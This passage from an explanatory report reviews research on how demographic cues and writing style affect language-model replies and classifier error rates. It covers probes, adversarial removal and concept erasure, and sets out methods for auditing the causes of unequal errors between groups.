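Human raters checked a sample of the rewrites and judged that 57 out of 60 still made the same request. But when they rated realism on a five-point scale, real requests averaged 4.37, men's-style rewrites 4.33 and women's-style rewrites only 3.35. One women's-style rewrite is a request for help to "sort of polish up" a cover letter for a sailing instructor, and it also includes "don't you think?", "don't you agree?" and "after all". Some of the difference in the replies may be due to such odd wording.

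The rewrites also exaggerate the difference between women and men. The women's-style e-mail requests averaged 9.0 hedges, almost three times as many as the men's-style ones, which averaged 3.3. In the job interviews that Kharchenko and colleagues cite, women used only 9% more hedges than men. Even if the replies depend strongly on hedging, the average woman and man would receive much more similar letters than the experiment suggests.

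It is also hard to tell which feature, or combination of features, caused any difference in the replies, because the researchers changed several at once. For the women's style, they asked for "polite forms" and more pronouns, including "I", although they otherwise treat "I" as more typical of men. For the men's style, they asked for shorter sentences, more assertive verbs and more numbers.

### Crossing style with names

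Van Koevering and Field used a two-by-two design to compare style with stated identity. Each request appeared in both styles, and each style appeared with a woman's and a man's name. They took the names from the most common in the 1990 US census and added them in a final instruction, such as "Sign off as Mary".

This design separates three possible effects. If style affects the model's replies, they will differ between the two styles whichever name is present, and if the name affects them, they will differ between names whichever style is present. Style and name may also interact. For example, a man's name might weaken the effect of a request written in the women's style because it contradicts the other signs.

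The researchers found significant effects of style on several measures, but no significant effect of names and no interaction. They describe style as having large effects and names as having none. The differences below, calculated from their reported averages, are less clear-cut.

| Replies | Women's style minus men's style | Woman's name minus man's name |
|---|---|---|
| E-mails: length | −11 words | −8 words |
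| E-mails: Flesch reading ease | +1.7 points | −1.0 point |
| E-mails: school grade level | −0.3 grades | 0.0 grades |
| Job applications: length | 0 words | −2 words |
| Job applications: Flesch reading ease | +3.6 points | +0.2 points |
| Job applications: school grade level | −0.4 grades | +0.1 grades |

For job applications, style clearly mattered more than the name. For e-mails, the difference in reading ease was statistically significant between styles but not between names, although the difference between names was more than half as large. Neither style nor name significantly affected the length of replies, even though the paper's abstract lists shorter replies among its main findings.

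The effects of style are also modest. The Flesch–Kincaid formula uses sentence and word length to estimate the school grade a reader needs, so a gap of 0.4 grades is less than half a year of schooling.

### Gender or hedging

Van Koevering and Field suggest that language models "may use linguistic register as a proxy for gender". A model might infer from the hedges that the user is a woman and then write what it associates with women. A simpler explanation is that the model responds directly to the hedging. Someone who writes "Maybe we could draft this together?" is asking for help conversationally, and a conversational reply would suit that request from anybody.

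One of the printed examples supports the simpler explanation. A direct request for an e-mail produced only the e-mail, while the version beginning "Let's compose an email together" produced a reply that opened with "I'd be happy to help you" and introduced the draft. An opening like this makes a reply easier to read and less formal, even if the e-mail is no simpler. The researchers do not mention removing such openings before they measured the replies.

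The results for names also fit the simpler explanation. If the model were inferring gender and acting on it, a woman's name should have shifted the replies in the same direction as the women's style, but in the e-mails, the reading-ease difference between names ran in the opposite direction. This is not strong evidence against the proxy explanation, because "Sign off as Mary" is a weak sign of the user's gender. People often draft e-mails for someone else, and a model might already have inferred the user's gender from the style.

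Testing one feature at a time would help to show whether the model is responding to signs of gender or to tentative wording. Hedges, "we" and "lovely" are all associated with women, but only hedges make a request more tentative. If "we" and "lovely" also led to simpler replies when the request contained no hedges, it would be more plausible that the features act as a proxy for gender. If only hedges had an effect, there would be little reason to explain it by gender.

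Whether the model responds to hedging itself or infers gender from it affects the remedy more than the harm. If women do hedge more in their requests, they will receive simpler letters more often in either case. But removing every trace of gender from the model would solve the problem only if the model was inferring gender.

### Whether the models mirrored the requests

The simplest form of the hedging explanation is that models mirror the style they receive, so a readable request gets a readable reply. Van Koevering and Field tested this by using each feature of a request to predict the same feature of the reply. The reading ease of the request accounted for 25% of the variation in the reading ease of job applications and 8% for e-mails. The highest figure for any measure of complexity was 34%. They concluded that simple mirroring could not explain their results.

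Low percentages don't justify that conclusion. Most of the variation between replies comes from what people asked for, and very little comes from the difference between the two styles. If two groups of equal size differ by δ on average, and the standard deviation across all the replies is σ, that difference accounts for δ²/(4σ²) of the variation. With a difference of 3.6 points in reading ease and a standard deviation of, say, 12 points, that is about 2%. A factor that explains 25% of the variation could easily account for that entire difference.

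A more direct check would predict the reply from both the style version and the request's reading ease, then measure how much of the difference between styles remained. The researchers did something similar for four features copied from the requests. GPT-4's e-mails averaged 1.5 hedges after women's-style requests and 1.0 after men's-style ones, and its job applications also repeated some of the other features. These copied features explained only part of the effect, and only for a few measures. Copied hedges are therefore probably not the whole explanation, but the model could still have matched a request's general tone without repeating its hedges.

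### Probes for style and names

Van Koevering and Field also examined the internal activity of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model with 28 layers. They trained probes, simple classifiers that predict a property of the text from that activity. At the fifth layer, a probe told the two styles apart with 98.8% accuracy. A probe for the gender of the sign-off name also did best at the fifth layer, but its accuracy was only 71.7%, compared with 50% for guessing.

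The paper gives two accounts of how names and style are related in the model, and they are hard to reconcile. According to the abstract, the model encodes names "in the same representational space" as style, which suggests a shared mechanism. According to the section on the probes, names and style occupy "largely orthogonal subspaces" within the same layer. If two subspaces are orthogonal, the model's activity can change along one without changing along the other. That would count against a shared mechanism, because a more feminine style would not make the model represent the user as having a woman's name.

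Neither description has direct support. Both probes worked best at the fifth layer, but this shows only that the model had both kinds of information available there. The claim of orthogonality rests on the style probe working equally well with men's and women's names. A more informative test would apply the name probe to requests without names. If it classified requests written in a women's style as having women's names, that would support the proxy explanation.

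The lower accuracy for names may also be partly an artefact, because the researchers averaged the model's activity over the whole request before training the probes. Averaging dilutes a name, which is only a word or two, much more than a style, which affects words throughout the request. Even an accurate probe shows only what information is present, not whether the model uses it.

One experiment tested what the model used by replacing its activations on a women's-style request with those from the men's-style version, one layer at a time. Replacing activations in the early layers changed the model's next word most. But the two versions differ in wording, tone and sometimes length, so this can't show that the model was using gender.

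The researchers also pushed the model's activity in the direction that separated the two styles. Pushing towards the women's style produced phrases such as "I'm not sure if" and "I think you're probably", and pushing the other way produced broken formatting. The direction clearly had something to do with hedging, but nothing in the printed outputs suggests that it also represented women.

### Whether different cues measure the same thing

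If a name, a dialect and a statement such as "I am a woman" lead to different results, it is unclear which of them measures a model's response to gender. This is a question of construct validity, or whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed checking for convergent validity, where different ways of measuring the same thing agree, and discriminant validity, where measurements of different things differ.

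Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic Probing of Large Language Models Lacks Construct Validity*, applied both checks to signs of race and gender. They asked three language models questions about health, salaries and the law, such as whether someone with unexplained weight loss should see a doctor. They signalled the user's identity with a first name, an earlier conversation, an explicit statement or, for race only, African American English. The models had to answer yes or no, or give a salary in dollars. The questions had no reference answers, so the study measures changes in advice, not errors.

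For each question, the researchers calculated how much adding a cue changed the model's answer, then correlated these changes. The invented figures below show the percentage-point change in how often a model advises someone to see a doctor.

| Complaint | Woman's name | Man's name | Earlier conversation by a woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headache | +4 | +5 | +6 |
| Sprained ankle | −2 | −2 | +1 |
| Blurred vision | +6 | +6 | +3 |
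| Sore throat | 0 | +1 | −1 |

The changes caused by women's and men's names have a correlation of 0.99, while those caused by a woman's name and a woman's conversation have a correlation of only 0.67. The model seems to react to the presence of a name more than to the gender it suggests.

Tonneau and colleagues found much the same for race. Changes for Black and White users correlated at about 0.98 when the kind of cue was the same. Changes for users of the same race correlated at only about 0.66 when the kind of cue differed. Names and explicit statements agreed fairly well (0.84), while African American English agreed least with the other cues (0.49). The researchers describe their results for gender as similar.

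A model can treat two groups differently even when its answers for them are highly correlated. If every figure in the "man's name" column were ten points higher, its correlation with the other columns would be unchanged, but men would receive different advice. The researchers therefore also compared average answers. With names and earlier conversations, the averages were nearly equal for Black and White users. With dialect and explicit statements, they often differed, sometimes in opposite directions. On identical legal questions, some cues made GPT-5.2 answer "yes" more often for Black users, and others less often.

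Some of the pattern in the correlations may come from chance. Each question had 200 versions for each list of names but only one in African American English. Averaging over 200 versions removes most of the random variation in a model's answers, so the dialect results contain much more of it, which lowers their correlations. But the researchers subtracted the same no-cue answer from every cue's result, and any random variation in that answer raises all the correlations. The correlations of 0.98 and 0.66 are therefore rough measures of how far the cues agree.

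### Whether the model recognises the cue

A cue can only show how a model reacts to an identity if the model associates the cue with that identity. Tonneau and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B, one of their three models, to guess the user's race from the same prompts.

| Cue | Black users the model identified as Black |
|---|---|
| Explicit statement | 99.4% |
| African American English | 14.8% |
| First name, depending on the list | 4.8% to 11.5% |
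| Earlier conversation, depending on the collection | 0.1% to 1.7% |

When race was not stated explicitly, the model guessed "White" for nearly everyone. So if names and earlier conversations don't change its advice, the model may treat both races alike, or it may have failed to detect the cue. The guesses are an imperfect measure of detection, because a model may react to a sign of race without naming the race when asked. The researchers ran this check only for race, but an auditor can also run it for age or gender.

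A model may also detect a cue but infer the wrong age or gender from it. In Lee's small case study, models attributed each of three exam answers to a 17-year-old boy, a 28-year-old woman or a 45-year-old man. The three least accurate models attributed the boy's formal, hedged answer to the woman in 72 of 126 trials. Because each option combined an age with a gender, the results cannot show whether these models associated the answer with adults or with women.

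The form of the question mattered too. When Lee asked for an age without offering options, these three models never came within three years of the boy's age. Even Claude Fable 5, which had nearly always chosen the right option, came that close in only 26% of trials. The study measured guesses about the author, so a wrong guess doesn't show that the model would also misjudge the content of the answer.

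### Style that comes with the cue

Cues to identity also differ in style. Tonneau and colleagues used the Flesch–Kincaid formula to measure the grade level of all their prompts, which averaged 6.1 for prompts without a cue. An earlier conversation raised the grade level by about five grades, an explicit statement of identity by 1.6, and a name by 1.1 to 1.3. African American English lowered it by 0.7. The kind of cue accounted for 45% of the variation in grade level.

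Readability was associated with the advice even after the researchers controlled for the question, the race they had signalled and the race the model had guessed. For each extra grade of reading level, Llama 3.1 8B was 1.3 percentage points less likely to recommend a doctor. At that rate, the five extra grades that come with an earlier conversation would lower the likelihood by more than six points. The likelihood differed by only 0.3 points between users signalled as Black and those signalled as White, but it was 5.9 points higher for users the model guessed were Black than for those it guessed were White.

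The estimate for readability probably includes other effects, because prompts with an earlier conversation are longer and contain the model's own previous answers, and either could change its advice. The estimate still shows how easily an auditor could mistake a reaction to style for a reaction to race or gender. Comparing a woman's conversation with a man's of similar length and difficulty would be safer than comparing it with a prompt that has no conversation.

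### Six ways to signal a user's identity

*One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) compared six cues to a user's age, gender and race. Some cues gave the user's name or stated the user's identity, either in the user's message or in the system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to the model). Others were earlier conversations, written by real people or by language models. Seven models answered 1,666 questions with each cue.

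Across all the questions, the answers with different cues had correlations between 0.91 and 0.96. These are much higher than the correlations Tonneau and colleagues found, but they don't show that the cues' effects agree better, because Weeber and colleagues correlated the answers themselves, while Tonneau and colleagues correlated the changes that the cues caused. Most answers depend mainly on the question. A model that recommends a doctor for chest pain but not for a paper cut will do so with any cue, so the correlation is high even if the cues have unrelated effects.

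The cues led to very different conclusions about bias. The researchers tested for differences between groups in 24 cases, each pairing one task with age, gender or race.

| Cue | Combinations with a significant difference between groups |
|---|---|
| Name in the system prompt | 1 of 24 |
| Earlier conversation by a real person | 9 of 24 |
| Identity stated in the user's message | 20 of 24 |

An auditor would have found almost no bias using only names, but would have found it nearly everywhere using only explicit statements. Real conversations are the most natural of these cues, but the researchers used only five per group and did not control their topics. Some of the nine differences could be due to what those few people happened to discuss.

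Age had the clearest effects when the user's message or the system prompt stated it. Models then recommended medical attention more often to older users than to younger ones, by over ten percentage points, and suggested salaries up to $5,000 higher for older users. These differences don't necessarily reflect stereotypes, since older people on average have more health problems and more work experience.

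Two of the tasks had reference labels, which makes them closer to an audit of a classifier. In one, the models judged whether the writer of a Reddit post was at fault in a dispute, and in the other, whether a medical claim was true. With some cues, accuracy was more than five points lower for non-binary users than for men. On the Reddit task, the age group with the highest accuracy depended on the cue. These differences in error rates are between users who asked the model for a judgement. The posts and claims were the same for all users, so the differences don't show how well the models judge different groups' own writing.

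### Stated or implied identity

Researchers disagree about whether models react more strongly to identity when a prompt states it or only implies it.

| Study | Stated identity | Implied identity | Outcome | Stronger effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Koevering and Field | sign-off name | style of the request | generated letters | implied |
| *ImplicitBBQ* | "old man" | "has wrinkles" | choice between answers | implied |
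| Weeber and colleagues | age or gender in the user's message | earlier conversation | mostly yes-or-no answers | stated |

*ImplicitBBQ* tests models with questions that the context doesn't answer. For example, the context describes one person with wrinkles and another with smooth skin, and the question is which of them has trouble remembering things. The right answer is "unknown". Eight open-weight models got 87% of such questions right when the context stated each person's group and 27% when it only described signs of the group, such as wrinkles. On a scale where 0 means no bias and 1 means that every answer follows the stereotype, average bias rose from 0.05 with stated groups to 0.31 with signs, and bias on age rose from 0.03 to 0.30. Gender was the least affected of the six characteristics tested.

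The models were right at least 93% of the time when the descriptions were irrelevant, such as "has a blue pen", so they did not simply fail to understand the longer prompts. Among three commercial models, bias rose for one and fell slightly for two. These results may have little bearing on implicit cues in writing. "Has wrinkles" describes a person in the question and nearly states their age, while a hedge is a far weaker sign of who wrote a text. The researchers also kept only descriptions on which human annotators largely agreed.

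Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, report the opposite result for dialect. They presented models with two writers, one of standard German and one of a dialect such as Bavarian, and either named the dialect or showed a passage written in it. The models matched the writers with adjectives such as "uneducated" or with jobs such as psychiatrist and farmworker. Both cues led to stereotyped answers, but naming the dialect led to more.

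The disagreement may arise because developers have trained models to avoid stereotypes about openly mentioned age and gender but have paid less attention to German dialects, though none of these studies tested that. It may also arise because "stated" covers cues of very different strength. Van Koevering and Field stated gender only through a name, and in Weeber and colleagues' comparison, names had far less effect than explicit statements. A fairer comparison would add a sentence such as "I am a woman" to requests in both styles. Few people write that when they ask for help with an e-mail, so the result would show whether the model can react to a user's gender, but not how often it does so in ordinary use.

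## Testing whether a classifier has learned to use signs of the author's identity

An auditor who finds an error gap may suspect that the classifier treats signs of a male or older author as evidence for one of its labels. That suspicion combines three claims that need separate tests.

| Claim | Usual test | What a positive result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The text reveals the author's group | Train a separate classifier to predict the group from the text | Whether the audited classifier picks up the same cues |
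| The classifier's internal state encodes the group | Train a probe to predict the group from that state | Whether the output makes any use of it |
| The output depends on signs of the group | Change the training data, the text or the internal state, and see whether the output changes | Whether the change also affected style or topic that the task needs |

Researchers sometimes present evidence for one of these claims as if it supported the next.

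### Whether the text reveals the author's group

*Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (Elazar and Goldberg, 2018) used tweets by 436 people. Annotators had worked out each person's age and gender from LinkedIn profiles. A small neural network trained to predict gender from a single tweet was right 67.7% of the time. Another, trained to tell people aged 18 to 34 from older people, was right 64.8% of the time. Guessing would give 50% in both cases.

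An auditor may also want to know whether any single cue gives the author away. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, proposes a measure of "proxy capacity" for the inputs to lending models. For each value of an input, or each range of values, it takes the share of people with that value who belong to the group. The input counts as a proxy if the largest of these shares reaches

*T* = *B*π / (1 − π + *B*π),

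where π is the group's share of the whole population and *B* is how many times more common the value must be inside the group than outside it. With *B* = 19, which Sharma uses as an illustration, the threshold for a group that makes up half the population is 95%. In a standard dataset about American adults, "husband" was a proxy for being male.

A single hedge would fall far below that threshold. In the job interviews that Kharchenko and colleagues cite, women hedged only slightly more often than men, so if women and men speak the same amount, about 52% of the hedges come from women. Many such cues together can still reveal the author's gender.

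Sharma tested the method only on synthetic and tabular data and suggests applying it to text in future work. A second classifier would estimate the author's group from the whole text, and a language model or other tool would rewrite any text that revealed too much. This system would measure what the text reveals about the author's group, but not whether the audited classifier uses that information.

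### Probing the internal state

In their main experiment, Elazar and Goldberg trained a classifier to detect whether a tweet mentioned another user. They deleted the user names, so the classifier had to rely on the remaining words. One part of the classifier turned each tweet into a vector (a list of numbers), and another turned the vector into an answer. For each answer, the training data had equal numbers of tweets by men and women, so knowing an author's gender did not help with the task.

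The researchers then trained a probe, a small neural network, to predict gender from the vectors alone. This network can detect more complicated patterns than the simplest kind of probe, a linear probe, which multiplies each number in the vector by a weight and adds up the results.

| Source of the prediction | Gender | Age |
|---|---|---|
| The tweet itself | 67.7% | 64.8% |
| The classifier's vectors | 60.1% | 59.4% |
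| The vectors after adversarial training | 58.5% | 57.3% |

Adversarial training works like the networks that Zhu and colleagues used to hide speakers' ages. A second network, the adversary, is trained to predict the group from the vectors, while the classifier is trained to make those predictions fail. A new probe trained on the finished vectors still did better than chance, even though the adversary was right only about half the time by the end of training, which had suggested that the information was gone. Adversarial training removed only about a sixth of the probe's advantage over guessing for gender and a fifth for age, and it lowered the classifier's accuracy by about two points.

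The adversary's failure was misleading because training adjusts the vectors only until that particular adversary fails. Other patterns can remain, and a new probe can detect them. Using five adversaries at once lowered the gender probe's accuracy to 54.1%, but no version removed the information completely.

These probes may have been less reliable than they looked. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited*, Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues (2019), including Elazar, returned to the experiments and found that the probe did poorly on new samples, even of the same kind of text. They concluded that it relied on correlations specific to the original data. The data came from only 436 users, with up to 1,000 tweets from each, so a probe could have succeeded partly by recognising individual people's habits or topics. An auditor should therefore test a probe on authors whose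 texts were not used to train it.

### Information that the output ignores

Elazar and Goldberg write in their abstract that classifiers trained on text "likely condition on" the author's demographic attributes. Their probes don't support this claim, because a probe can detect information that the classifier doesn't use. Suppose a classifier's vector has two numbers, one that rises with the word "you" and one that rises with "lol". If the output depends only on the first number, a probe may still predict gender from the second. Training rewards correct answers but doesn't force a network to discard information it doesn't need.

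In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) found this kind of separation in language models that judged whether a person or an AI had written a German text. The study didn't cover age or gender, but the logic of the test is the same. Laubrock measured discrimination with *d′*, roughly the distance in standard deviations between the average scores of the two kinds of text. Zero means no discrimination, and a negative value means that the average scores are in the reverse of the correct order.

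For newspaper articles, probes achieved a *d′* of at least 1.65 in every model. When Laubrock asked the models directly, the final version of OLMo 3 had a *d′* of 0.04, so its answers made almost no use of the difference. Qwen3 8B had a *d′* of −1.01, because its answers favoured "AI" more strongly for the human texts than for the AI texts. A good probe result therefore doesn't show whether a model uses the information, or in which direction.

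Laubrock's controls are also useful for auditors. Classifiers that only counted words matched or outperformed the probes, so a probe's success may reflect the words in the text more than anything the model has computed. When Laubrock applied probes trained on newspaper articles to chat messages, the probes for two of the model families ranked the messages in the wrong order. A "gender direction" learned from reviews might similarly rank tweets in the wrong order.

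It would be stronger evidence if no probe of any kind could predict the author's group from the classifier's internal state. The output is computed from that state, so it could not differ systematically between the groups. But this would only guarantee that each group receives the same share of each label, not that the error rates are equal. Suppose half of men's posts and half of women's posts are hateful, and a classifier flags half of each. It could still misclassify 30% of men's posts and 20% of women's, even though the label could not be used to predict the author's gender. To rule out such a gap, gender has to be unpredictable from the internal state among posts with the same reference label.

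Conversely, some chest X-ray classifiers in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) had small gaps between demographic groups even though probes could easily identify the patients' group. *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models* (Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard, 2023) likewise shows that a model's internal associations and the fairness of its performance can be independent.

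### Skewing the training data on purpose

Changing a classifier's training data tests more directly whether its output can come to depend on signs of identity. Liu and colleagues did this in their mention-detection experiment, using the same collection of tweets as Elazar and Goldberg. Their training sets had equal numbers of positive and negative examples and equal numbers of tweets from each author group, but one group had four positive examples for every negative one, and the other had the reverse ratio.

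In such data, men's tweets are positive 80% of the time and women's 20%, so signs of gender help to predict whether a tweet is positive. If a tweet's wording makes it 65% likely that a man wrote it, the probability that it is positive, from that evidence alone, is 0.65 × 80% + 0.35 × 20% = 59%. A classifier trained to make as few errors as possible will tend to learn to use these signs.

| Author group | Positive examples in training | False positive rate | False negative rate |
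|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 80% | 23.9% | 13.1% |
| Women | 20% | 12.3% | 23.0% |
| Aged 18 to 34 | 80% | 24.9% | 16.5% |
| Aged 35 or over | 20% | 9.9% | 26.4% |

The reported rates imply that half of each group's test tweets were positive, so the test data did not have the training data's skew. The classifier still mislabeled negative tweets as positive more often for the group whose training tweets had mostly been positive, and it missed more of the other group's positive tweets. It was not given the writers' profiles or names, so it must have picked up the difference between the groups from the wording of the tweets.

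The researchers chose the size and direction of the skew, and reversing it would presumably have reversed the gaps. The experiment therefore shows what a classifier can learn, but it doesn't explain why a deployed classifier makes more errors on one group's writing. The deployed classifier's training data may be skewed much less, or in another direction, or the gap may have a different cause. To apply the result to that classifier, an auditor would at least need to know how the labels in its training data were distributed between the groups.

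A milder skew has a much smaller effect. *Style Pooling* (Mireshghallah and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2021) trained classifiers to distinguish blogs by students from blogs by people in the arts. It varied the share of teenagers among the students, with the opposite share among the people in the arts.

| Teenagers among the students | Students correctly identified: teenagers' rate minus adults' |
|---|---|
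| 95% | 54 points |
| 80% | 35 points |
| 65% | 12 points |
| 50% | 4 points |

They also rewrote the test blogs automatically to avoid words much more common in one age group. At the 80% level, this cut the gap from 35 points to 18 and barely changed the classifier's accuracy, but at the 65% level it cut the gap by only one point. The output at the 80% level had become much less dependent on signs of age, even though age remained almost as predictable. In a separate test on the blogs, a classifier could predict the author's age 65% of the time before the same kind of rewriting and 61% after. Some of the avoided words may have reflected topic rather than style.

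### Comparing the words that matter

To check that the skewed classifier was relying on words that revealed the author's group, Liu and colleagues trained a second classifier of the same design to predict the group. They then trained an "explainer" for each classifier, a network that gives every word in a text a weight, called its saliency, with the weights adding up to one. They trained each explainer to make the text, with each word scaled by its weight, as informative as possible about the classifier's output.

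The invented weights below are for the tweet "lol are you coming".

| Word | Predicting gender | Detecting mentions, balanced training | Detecting mentions, skewed training |
|---|---|---|---|
| lol | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| are | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| you | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| coming | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

To compare two sets of weights *P* and *Q*, the researchers used the Jensen–Shannon divergence. With *M* as the average of the two,

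JS(*P*, *Q*) = ½ Σ *P* log₂(*P*/*M*) + ½ Σ *Q* log₂(*Q*/*M*).

The divergence between two sets of word weights is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they fall on entirely different words. In the example, the classifier's divergence from the gender weights is 0.34 after balanced training and 0.10 after skewed training, so the skewed classifier relies more on the words that predict gender.

In the experiments, the divergence was large and the gap in positive outputs was small when the training data were balanced. As the data became more skewed, the divergence fell and the gap grew. This pattern is consistent with the classifier having learned to use signs of the author's group.

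The amount of overlap in a single classifier would be harder to interpret, because a word can reveal the author's group and still be a good reason for the answer. Liu and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the task has nothing to do with the author's group. But "you" is good evidence that a tweet is part of a conversation, and Bamman and colleagues found that women on Twitter used more pronouns, so a classifier that relies on "you" to detect conversation could overlap with one that predicts gender. The change in overlap is better evidence, since "you" has the same legitimate uses whether or not the data are skewed.

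### Correcting the classifier or balancing the data

Liu and colleagues also tried to reduce the gaps without collecting more tweets. Their correction adds a layer that weights each word before the classifier processes it. As in Elazar and Goldberg's experiment, they train an adversary to predict the author's group, here from the weighted words. Training raises the weights of words that help with the main task and lowers the weights of words that help predict the group.

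They compared this correction with two alternatives. One gave the rarer combinations of group and label more weight in training. The other added tweets until each group had equal numbers of positive and negative examples.

| Method | Gender: false positive gap | Gender: accuracy | Age: false positive gap | Age: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skewed data, no change | 11.6 points | 81.9% | 15.0 points | 80.6% |
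| Reweighted examples | 12.7 points | 81.9% | 16.5 points | 80.7% |
| Correction | 4.0 points | 81.7% | 7.3 points | 80.4% |
| Added tweets | 0.8 points | 84.1% | 3.7 points | 84.1% |

Balancing the data reduced both gaps more than the correction did, including with another type of neural network. The comparison isn't quite fair, because adding examples to turn a ratio of four to one into one to one makes the training set 60% larger. The extra data probably explains at least some of the higher accuracy. Training on a set of the original size with balanced labels would have shown how much of the improvement came from balance alone.

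The correction sometimes worked better than balancing. On a sentiment task with authors grouped by race, the false positive gap was 23.6 points with skewed data, 21.0 after balancing and 6.1 after the correction. Liu and colleagues suggest that some training texts contained no language typical of either group and so did not help balance the data.

The failure of reweighting is puzzling, because it should also have weakened the link between group and label. In one comparison by race, the reweighted model's reported fairness and accuracy results were all identical to the unchanged model's, so the weights may not have worked as intended.

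### How language models represent their users

A language model may infer a person's gender without being trained on a skewed task. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) studied four open models with 1 to 24 billion parameters in *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*. They trained linear probes on 2,500 artificial messages in which users stated their gender, race and social class. The messages also mentioned people with different characteristics, so that the probes would learn to identify the user's characteristics rather than anyone else's.

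The researchers then applied the probes to messages that stated none of these. When users gave only a first name, the probe for the model Magistral ranked a woman's name as more female than a man's 98.9% of the time. When users gave only an occupation, the probes' gender scores rose with the actual share of women in that occupation, with correlations of 0.79 to 0.87 in the three largest models.

This is better evidence than an ordinary probe provides. A probe trained on "I'm a woman" cannot have learned which jobs women tend to hold, so the link between them must come from the model. Van Koevering and Field did not run this kind of transfer test on their probes for style and names. Still, the model could be associating nursing with women in general without treating this particular user as a woman.

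To test whether the models used the information, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti changed the internal state *h* while a model was answering:

*h* → *h* + α*v*,

where *v* is the direction that the gender probe had found and α is the strength of the change. They asked questions such as whether the user's first name was Luna or Max. As they increased α, the answers shifted from one name to the other. The direction therefore affects what a model says when someone asks it to guess the user's gender.

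The evidence about other outputs is weaker. The researchers told GPT-5 which sport a user played and asked it to choose between a stereotypically male job and a stereotypically female one. According to the paper's text, it chose the male job 82.7% of the time for users who played typically male sports and 62.5% of the time for those who played typically female ones. But the chart's caption suggests that 62.5% may be the share of *female* jobs, which would make the difference about 45 points instead of 20.

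These experiments don't establish the abstract's claim that the internal representations "actively shape" career advice. The researchers had no access to GPT-5's internal state and did not report changing the gender direction in any model while it gave career advice. GPT-5 might link boxing directly to certain jobs without inferring the user's gender.

The study used names, jobs and preferences as cues, not writing style, and did not cover age. An auditor could extend it by training a probe on messages that state the writer's age or gender, then applying it to texts that differ only in style. If the probe's output changed with style, the auditor could alter the model's activations along the probe's direction while the model classified the texts, and measure the error gap again.

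### Removing the identity direction

One way to alter the internal state is to remove the direction that separates the groups. Suppose a sentiment classifier's state has one number for hedging and one for emoticons, and women's reviews average 0.4 higher than men's on the first and 0.3 higher on the second. The line between the two averages then has the direction (0.8, 0.6). The simplest method subtracts from each review's state its component along that line.

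A review with a score of 1 for hedging and 0 for emoticons has a component of 0.8 along the line. Subtracting that component leaves 0.36 for hedging and −0.48 for emoticons. Men's and women's average states are now equal, but the classifier has also lost most of its information about how tentative the review is. If the error gap shrinks, that may be because the classifier had been using signs of gender or because it can no longer respond properly to hedging.

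More refined methods try to limit this damage. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) explains that a linear probe fails whenever the altered state has zero covariance with the group. Many alterations achieve this, and a method called LEACE chooses the one that changes the states least. The paper's method, SPLICE, also keeps the state's covariance with the correct answer unchanged.

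They compared the methods on Llama models, using sentences about people in various professions. They aimed to remove stereotypes, such as plumbers being men, while keeping factual gender, as in "waitress". In Llama 3 8B, a one-unit rise in a word's factual score for maleness originally multiplied the odds of "he" over "she" by 19. LEACE reduced this factor to 7.7, and SPLICE reduced it to 13.4. All the methods greatly reduced the effect of stereotypes, and they differed mainly in how much useful information they also removed. In two Llama 2 models, SPLICE instead distorted the factual effect by raising it well above its original level.

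The choice between such methods matters to an auditor who leaves the rest of the classifier unchanged. Holstege and colleagues prove that if a developer retrains the final linear layer afterwards without regularisation (a penalty on large weights), all methods that remove the same direction lead to identical predictions.

Linear methods can also leave patterns that a more flexible probe would detect. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) found that in controlled settings, existing methods either left much of the unwanted information or destroyed everything useful. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) outperforms earlier methods on biographies and tweets, but still measures success as a trade-off between hiding group membership and staying accurate on the task.

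SPLICE requires the direction for the group to be distinct from the direction for the correct answer. If hedging is the only sign of both the author's gender and how much the author liked the hotel in a set of reviews, no method can remove the information about gender and keep the information about opinion. If there are other signs of gender, an auditor can learn a direction for hedging from women's reviews alone, so that it can't represent the difference between women and men, and remove that direction instead of the gender direction. If this narrows the error gap as much as removing the gender direction does, the experiment gives no reason to think the classifier was responding to gender.

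## What can be concluded about the cause of unequal error rates

A classifier that does not use an author's gender can still make more errors on men's writing than on women's. The gap may come from the texts, the reference labels, the training data or the test setup, or from several of these at once. To distinguish these causes, an auditor changes or adds one thing at a time and measures the gap again.

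| Possible cause | What to change or add | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Composition of the test set | Give both groups the same items or the same writing task | The gap shrinks |
| Wrong reference labels | Relabel a sample, if possible with the authors' own labels | The gap shrinks although the classifier's outputs stay the same |
| Decision threshold | Compare how well the scores rank texts within each group | The ranking is equally good for both groups |
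| Different base rates (shares of true positives) | Compare how often a flag is right in each group | Flags are about equally reliable although the error rates differ |
| Less information in one group's texts | Have people who don't know the authors label the same texts | They also make more errors on that group, and retraining doesn't help |
| Too little or unbalanced training data | Retrain with more of the scarce texts | The gap shrinks on the same test texts |
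| Reliance on identity cues | Change a cue that has no bearing on the correct label | The output changes |

If retraining on more posts by men narrows the gap in error rates, the original data may have contained too few posts by men, or it may have contained enough but with an unusual mix of labels. Adding posts by men with the same mix of labels as before would help to tell these two causes apart.

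### Labels, thresholds and base rates

Wrong labels can create a gap in error rates even if the classifier is perfect. Suppose men wrote 100 hateful posts, and annotators mistakenly mark another 50 of their sarcastic posts as hateful. A perfect classifier flags only the 100, so it appears to miss a third of the posts labeled hateful. If the annotators make no such mistakes with women's posts, the audit will show a gap of 33 points, which disappears when the labels are corrected.

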